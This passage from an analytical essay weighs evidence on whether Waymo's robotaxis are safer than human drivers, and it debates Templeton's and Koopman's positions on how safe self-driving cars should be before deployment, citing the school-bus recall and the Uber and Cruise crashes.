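Neither study fully matches the roads Waymo drives on with those human drivers use. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Injuries are less likely on slower streets, and nobody has the mileage data by speed limit needed to correct for this.

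### What is known about deaths

By the time Waymo had driven 127 million miles, its cars had been in two fatal crashes. One was the January 2025 pile-up at a red light in San Francisco. In the other, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed the rider.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quoted the Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman, who divided Waymo's miles by the deaths in its crashes. He got one death per 63.5 million miles, which looks worse than the American average of one per 80 million. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, in The Argument, replied that the two figures count different things. The American figure divides deaths by everyone's miles, while the Waymo figure counts the whole death against one of several vehicles in the crash. In the IIHS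 data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash once per 45 million miles, so Waymo does slightly better on a like-for-like count. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, splits each death among the vehicles involved, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths, or one per 270 million miles.

A single crash would change these figures greatly. For the later record, Waymo's category of serious injury or death implies that its cars were in at most three fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, if no police reports are missing. Human drivers at the IIHS rate would be expected to have about six over that distance, but they would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance. The record on deaths is encouraging but does not yet show that Waymo is safer. Victor told Zipper that there was not enough mileage for a conclusion about fatal crashes alone.

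### Can the data be trusted?

Zipper extended that doubt to crashes in general. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, told him that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" and that researchers lacked the raw data. The Argument replied that anyone can download Waymo's crash list and match it to federal reports. Timothy Lee of the newsletter Understanding AI has done this repeatedly, and he went through nine months of reports for *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. He and his colleagues have occasionally found errors. Lee agreed that the comparison with human drivers would be more credible if someone other than Waymo made it. IIHS made one six months later, although it still had to get the mileage from Waymo.

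Koopman objected that Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles empty, with nobody inside who could be hurt. The IIHS data support him. Of the 64 crashes, 31 involved an empty Waymo, and 81% of those damaged only property, compared with 55% of the crashes with somebody aboard.

But empty cars cannot explain most of the difference. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. Koopman expected robotaxis to do a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis. Tripling Waymo's injury rate to adjust for that, including injuries to people outside the car, would still leave it 47% below the human benchmark.

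Liu and Koopman also doubted that a record built up over several versions of the software applies to the current one. Koopman suggested that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo does not divide its results by version, but it reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes at both 170 million and 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's method stayed the same, the newest 100 million miles must have been about as safe as the rest. This is good evidence about past updates, but it doesn't guarantee that the next one will be as safe.

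Crash counts can miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, and later that month many of them froze at San Francisco intersections during a power cut. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, argued that safety figures mean little without details of the remote staff who help the cars. Waymo replied that an outside auditor had found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. Templeton noted in 2020 that these staff can advise the cars but cannot drive them, so they could do little to stop an imminent crash. Still, Waymo's crash record is that of a service in which people support the software.

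IIHS accepted Waymo's record but criticised the federal reporting system behind it. Companies had filed duplicates and updates, so IIHS researchers had to reduce 1,692 reports to 977 incidents, then discard about a quarter of the incidents. Companies had completely redacted some narratives. IIHS counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported to police, but it could not calculate a rate because NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, said the system was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

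Templeton had hoped competition would solve this problem. In 2020 he wrote that if Waymo's rivals would not publish the same data, people should presume they were afraid to. Almost six years later, Waymo was still the only company that had published enough mileage for IIHS to calculate a crash rate.

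## How safe a robocar should be before deployment

Waymo built up its crash record after its cars had started carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Before a launch, a company or regulator has much less evidence. Templeton gave his fullest account of how to decide whether to launch in December 2018 on Brad Ideas, nine months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. He argued that almost any delay would lead to more deaths than a risky launch, because human drivers keep killing people in the meantime.

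### The cost of a year's delay

Templeton argues that robocar software gets safer mainly with miles driven, because engineers find most of its mistakes on real roads and then fix them. Early fleets are small, which limits the harm they can do even if the cars are bad. The fleet then grows until saturation, when robocars have spread as far as the market will take them. In Templeton's example, a fleet that starts at 0.25% of its final size and doubles every year reaches saturation in nine or ten years. Starting a year later delays saturation by about a year.

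He then imagined a terrible car that kills one person per million miles, 80 times the human rate. It would kill about 100 people in its first 100 million miles. The mature version would drive 500 million miles per death. At saturation, robocars would cover a trillion miles a year, about a third of American driving. Over that distance, human drivers would kill 12,500 people and robocars 2,000.

Each year of delay costs the whole difference. If the growth curve moves back by d years, the fleet is smaller in every year along the way, and the missing miles add up to d years of driving at full size. With M miles a year at saturation, and death rates per mile of h for humans and r for robocars, the number of lives lost is

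L = d × M × (h − r) = 1 × 10¹² × (1/80,000,000 − 1/500,000,000) = 10,500.

That is 29 lives a day. On a pure count, the 100 early deaths would pay for themselves if they brought the launch forward by three and a half days. The result changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Lives lost per year of delay | Head start that offsets 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton's figures | 10,500 | 3.5 days |
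| Driver aids halve the human death rate | 4,250 | 9 days |
| Delay moves saturation by only a tenth as much | 1,050 | 5 weeks |
| Both of these changes | 425 | 12 weeks |
| The safe car never arrives | 0 | None |

Templeton discussed all these possibilities. He thought that only an error of a few orders of magnitude would matter, but several ordinary doubts can combine to produce an error that large. With both changes and a one-in-five chance that the safe car ever arrives, a year's head start saves 85 lives on average but causes 100 deaths.

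Templeton is also guessing that an earlier launch leads to earlier saturation. When a reader asked for evidence, he answered that it was "a logical argument" and asked whether an iPhone launched in 2009 instead of 2007 would have been as common by 2012. His case is stronger for robotaxis than for phones, because a company has to map each city, test there and train staff, and money can speed this up only so much.

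How safe the mature car is matters less than which miles robocars replace. Avoiding a year of delay saves 10,000 lives if the mature car is five times safer than human drivers, and 11,250 if it is ten times safer. A reader objected that drunk drivers, who by his figure cause about 30% of fatal crashes, would not switch to robotaxis. If none of them did, the saving would fall to about 6,750 lives. Cheap rides could also create new traffic, but with Templeton's mature car, total deaths would rise only if more than 84% of robocar miles were new.

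The figure of 100 early deaths depends on the software improving before the fleet grows. A fleet launched at 0.25% of saturation would drive 2.5 billion miles in its first year, and the terrible car would kill 2,500 people over that distance. Templeton thought only someone "supremely incompetent" could get that far with such a car. Growth has been slow enough to leave time for the software to improve. Waymo drove about 50 million rider-only miles in the second quarter of 2026, a pace of about 200 million a year. That is 0.02% of the trillion miles a year at saturation, so even if its mileage doubled every year, Waymo would need about 12 more years to get there.

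In the comments, Templeton applied the calculation to the choice of a safety standard, using the example of a robocar that matches the average driver now and will match the best drivers in two years. He wrote that waiting would save three or four lives and lose 10,000, though he admitted that the two years was "a made up number". His own figures would give about 21,000 lives lost in a two-year delay, and perhaps six saved if the best drivers are twice as safe as average. On either estimate, waiting loses far more lives than it saves, as long as the delay also postpones saturation.

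### What Templeton recommends

Templeton presented the calculation as a theoretical exercise and did not adopt the body count as a rule. He accepted that most people judge harm they cause more harshly than harm they fail to prevent. He recommended "aggressive development with reasonable prudence", meaning that a team should take risks that are likely to speed up its work and avoid those that gain nothing. It should use simulators and test tracks for whatever it can learn there as quickly as on roads, and take special care around pedestrians and cyclists. Sending out prototypes without safety drivers would not be prudent, because well-funded companies can afford the drivers. He thought anyone who proposes a delay should have to justify it, just as people normally have to justify a risk.

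Templeton was vaguer about when to launch. He wrote that selling rides in a car less safe than human drivers was not "as outrageous a strategy as it sounds", and that companies should be free to deploy a car that is "probably safe" if they accept the liability, but he did not say how probable its safety should be. A reader cited his older statement that robocars would not win approval until they were safer than sober, alert drivers. Templeton replied that many teams would probably choose that target, but it looked too conservative for society's good.

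The same worry about delay shapes Templeton's views on regulation. In *Regulating Robocar Safety*, he pointed out that carmakers sold seat belts, airbags and anti-lock brakes for years before any rule covered them, and that the rules mostly forced laggards to catch up. He argued that regulators should wait until the industry shows a pattern of danger that it will not correct by itself. Until then, he would rely on liability, which makes a company pay if its mistake hurts somebody. Companies would certify their own cars, and a false certificate would expose them to heavier claims. He thought any government standards should set goals, such as how often software may fail, and leave the engineering open. He argued that developers themselves had not worked out how to prove a car safe, and that no outside body could recertify every software release.

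Templeton worried that liability might be too strong, because jurors see the person a robocar injured but not the people it saved. If robocars cut crashes by 90% but each crash cost 20 times as much in court, the total bill would double. Liability can also be too weak, a problem he discussed less, because it does little about dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone.

### Bystanders, teenagers and new drugs

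An anonymous reader on Brad Ideas objected that pedestrians never agreed to take part, and that nobody may risk one person's life without permission, even to save any number of others. Templeton answered that developers do not intend to kill anyone, and that people who drive to a party in bad weather endanger strangers for a much smaller benefit. He added that truck drivers kill 4,000 Americans a year so that goods arrive faster than by rail. He preferred to ask whether it is moral to raise the risk on the roads very slightly, for a short time, to reduce it massively later.

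This is a good answer for a car about as dangerous as ordinary traffic, and the reader was willing to accept the risk of a driver who obeys the law. But the answer does not justify the terrible car in Templeton's calculation. Society tolerates bad-weather driving, but it would ban a driver known to be 80 times as dangerous as average. Templeton said the question did not arise in practice, because Waymo had shown that a prototype with good safety drivers could match human safety.

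The reader also objected to a human average that includes drunk and reckless drivers. Templeton guessed that ordinary people cause about half of all deaths, and conceded that by the reader's standard robocars would have to be two or three times as good as the average driver. He noted that many teams were aiming for that anyway. Waymo's later record on injury crashes would meet this standard.

Templeton often compares robocars with teenagers. States license new drivers after a half-hour test, although everyone knows they are dangerous, because they need to get around and they improve with practice. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman replied that young drivers are a small share of traffic, mature within a few years, and benefit from other people making allowances for them. If every car in a city drove like an 18-year-old, the roads could be more dangerous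 for a long time. The comparison therefore supports letting a small fleet learn on public roads, but not expanding it before it has learned.

Templeton's comparison with medicine is more contentious. Citing unnamed studies, he wrote that drug approval saves thousands of people from harmful drugs but leaves millions to die waiting for good ones. A critic quoted by Schneier on Security drew the opposite lesson, arguing that a company testing a cancer drug cannot sidestep the rules for trials by saying that people would die of cancer anyway. Templeton conceded that cars kill bystanders, whereas drugs do not kill people who never take them. He suggested making companies pay more for harming bystanders than for harming willing passengers, which would compensate the victims without giving them a choice about the risk.

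### Koopman's margin of safety

Koopman wants a much larger safety margin than Templeton does. He has argued that robocars deployed at scale should be at least ten times safer than human drivers, and that designers should perhaps aim for a hundred times, because nobody knows before launch how safe a car will be. Deaths are too rare to measure in testing, as RAND's mileage figures show, and simulations can mislead. A car designed to be a hundred times safer could easily turn out to be only ten times safer. That remaining margin allows for an unlucky early crash, lawsuits over a defect shared by a whole fleet, and people's belief that they drive better than average.

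Templeton assumed that even mature robocars would not be much more than ten times safer than people. Waymo's injury rate is about 5.6 times better than its human benchmark, so even the best-documented fleet is less than ten times safer by that measure. If Templeton is right, a strict hundredfold standard would keep robocars off the road permanently, but Koopman is asking for a design estimate with wide error bars, not proof.

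In his later essay, Koopman set a lower bar for average safety. He argued that a robocar should be no worse than comparable human-driven cars, and that once it meets that standard, a team need not delay deployment just to improve the average. The two positions are consistent if a team needs the large margin before launch to be confident of reaching the minimum. His view on averages is also closer to Templeton's than the tone of the debate suggests.

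Their deeper disagreement is about harms that don't show up in an average. Koopman would also require that robocars obey traffic law except for good reason, add no substantial risk for any identifiable group, and avoid behaviour that would cost a human driver a licence. A car must meet every requirement, so a low crash rate cannot make up for running red lights. He imagines robotaxis that never kill their passengers but triple pedestrian deaths from the 2022 figure of 7,522. Total road deaths would still fall by more than 40%, but people who could not afford the rides would be in much more danger.

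Koopman based part of his case on a prediction that people would judge robotaxis incident by incident. He was replying to a reader who favoured whatever saves the most lives, and he added that judging robotaxis this way might not be the best approach on utilitarian grounds. Templeton expected the same reaction but had less respect for it. In his 2020 post on Brad Ideas, he called it "a quirk of humanity" that "people don't like being killed by robots" and would rather be killed by drunks. Calling it a quirk does not answer the pedestrian example, which is about who bears the risk. Templeton's advice to take special care of vulnerable road users suggests that he also thinks this matters.

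### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's handling of school buses is a real example of a dangerous exception to a good average safety record. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. In a letter published by NHTSA, the Austin school district listed 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses since the start of the 2025 school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that new software would solve the problem. In one of the five, a student was still in the road.

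Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it said a car could stop for a school bus and then set off again before the bus's signals ended, and linked this to features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles. Koopman objected in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the cars in the videos never visibly slowed. Waymo refused the schools' request to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It told a local television station that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers. Koopman replied that the risk to children was "not their gamble to make", and that no human driver could use a good record to excuse passing a school bus.

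He also tried to compare Waymo's violations with those of human drivers. Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, while he put the human figure at about one per 100. Comparing per car exaggerates the gap, because Waymo's cars average roughly 50,000 miles a year, perhaps four times as much as a private car. The difference per mile may be about threefold. That would still be much worse than human drivers, whom Waymo claimed to be aiming to outperform at this task. The district also reported that 98% of people who received one violation did not get a second that semester.

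Software was not the only cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes a 12 January case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a prompt asking a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

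In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

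This history is a problem for Templeton's claim that robocars "will not make the same mistake twice". He expected teams to fix some mistakes within hours and deploy the fixes within days or weeks, but these violations continued for months. Liability could do little to stop them, because none of the recorded violations injured anyone. NHTSA's recall does fit his rule that regulators should act once a dangerous pattern persists. His own idea of prudence also favours the schools, because keeping cars away from buses at pickup times would have delayed Waymo's growth very little.

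### When a crash costs more time than haste gains

In Templeton's calculation, haste saves lives only "as long as bad PR from incidents does not slow progress more". By his figures, a death that delays saturation by one month leads to another 875 deaths. A strict utilitarian would therefore have a strong reason to restrain a reckless team.

He had in mind Uber, one of whose test cars hit Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. Templeton, quoted by Snell, wrote in *All the things that went wrong in the Uber fatality* that a working lidar, or laser sensor, must have detected her at least three or four seconds before the impact. He blamed the safety driver, who was watching a video, and Uber's decision to cut the crew to one. According to Visual Expert, the NTSB also listed Arizona's oversight of testing as a contributing factor, which counts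 against leaving safety during testing to the companies.

Techdirt's *Arizona Bans Self-Driving Car Tests; Still Ignores How Many Pedestrians Get Killed* (2018) reported that Arizona had suspended Uber's tests indefinitely. Uber sold its self-driving business two years later, and Fortune (2024) wrote that it had never regained trust, though it was also trying to become profitable. Templeton argued in 2018 that even Uber's reckless path would save an immense number of lives overall. That could be true only if the path brought robocars sooner, and Uber never launched one of its own.

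Cruise got further, and was running driverless cars in San Francisco in October 2023 when a hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian in front of one. The car hit her, then dragged her 20 feet at 7 miles per hour as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permit and accused it of withholding footage of the dragging, according to Michigan Public (2023). Cruise had planned to operate in more than a dozen cities in 2024. Instead it grounded its fleet, its founders left, and it paid a $500,000 fine to settle a federal case, Tech Brew (2024) reported. It also paid the victim roughly $10 million. General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

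The crash was only one reason Cruise failed. Robotaxis were expensive, and an analyst told Tech Brew that GM had come to see the business as a "money pit". Much of the anger at Cruise was about what it had told regulators. An independent report criticised its hostile attitude towards them, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise might have survived the crash if it had been more open.

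Both cases support Templeton's warning for the companies themselves. The effect on the whole industry is less clear, because Waymo's total driverless mileage grew about 38-fold between October 2023 and June 2026. Nobody can say how much sooner robocars would have spread if Cruise had survived, or whether its example made Waymo more careful.

Templeton expected the worst backlash to follow the death of a pedestrian, particularly a child. Education Week (2026) reported that a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, but Waymo kept expanding, and by October it reportedly planned to increase its fleet fivefold to 20,000 cars.
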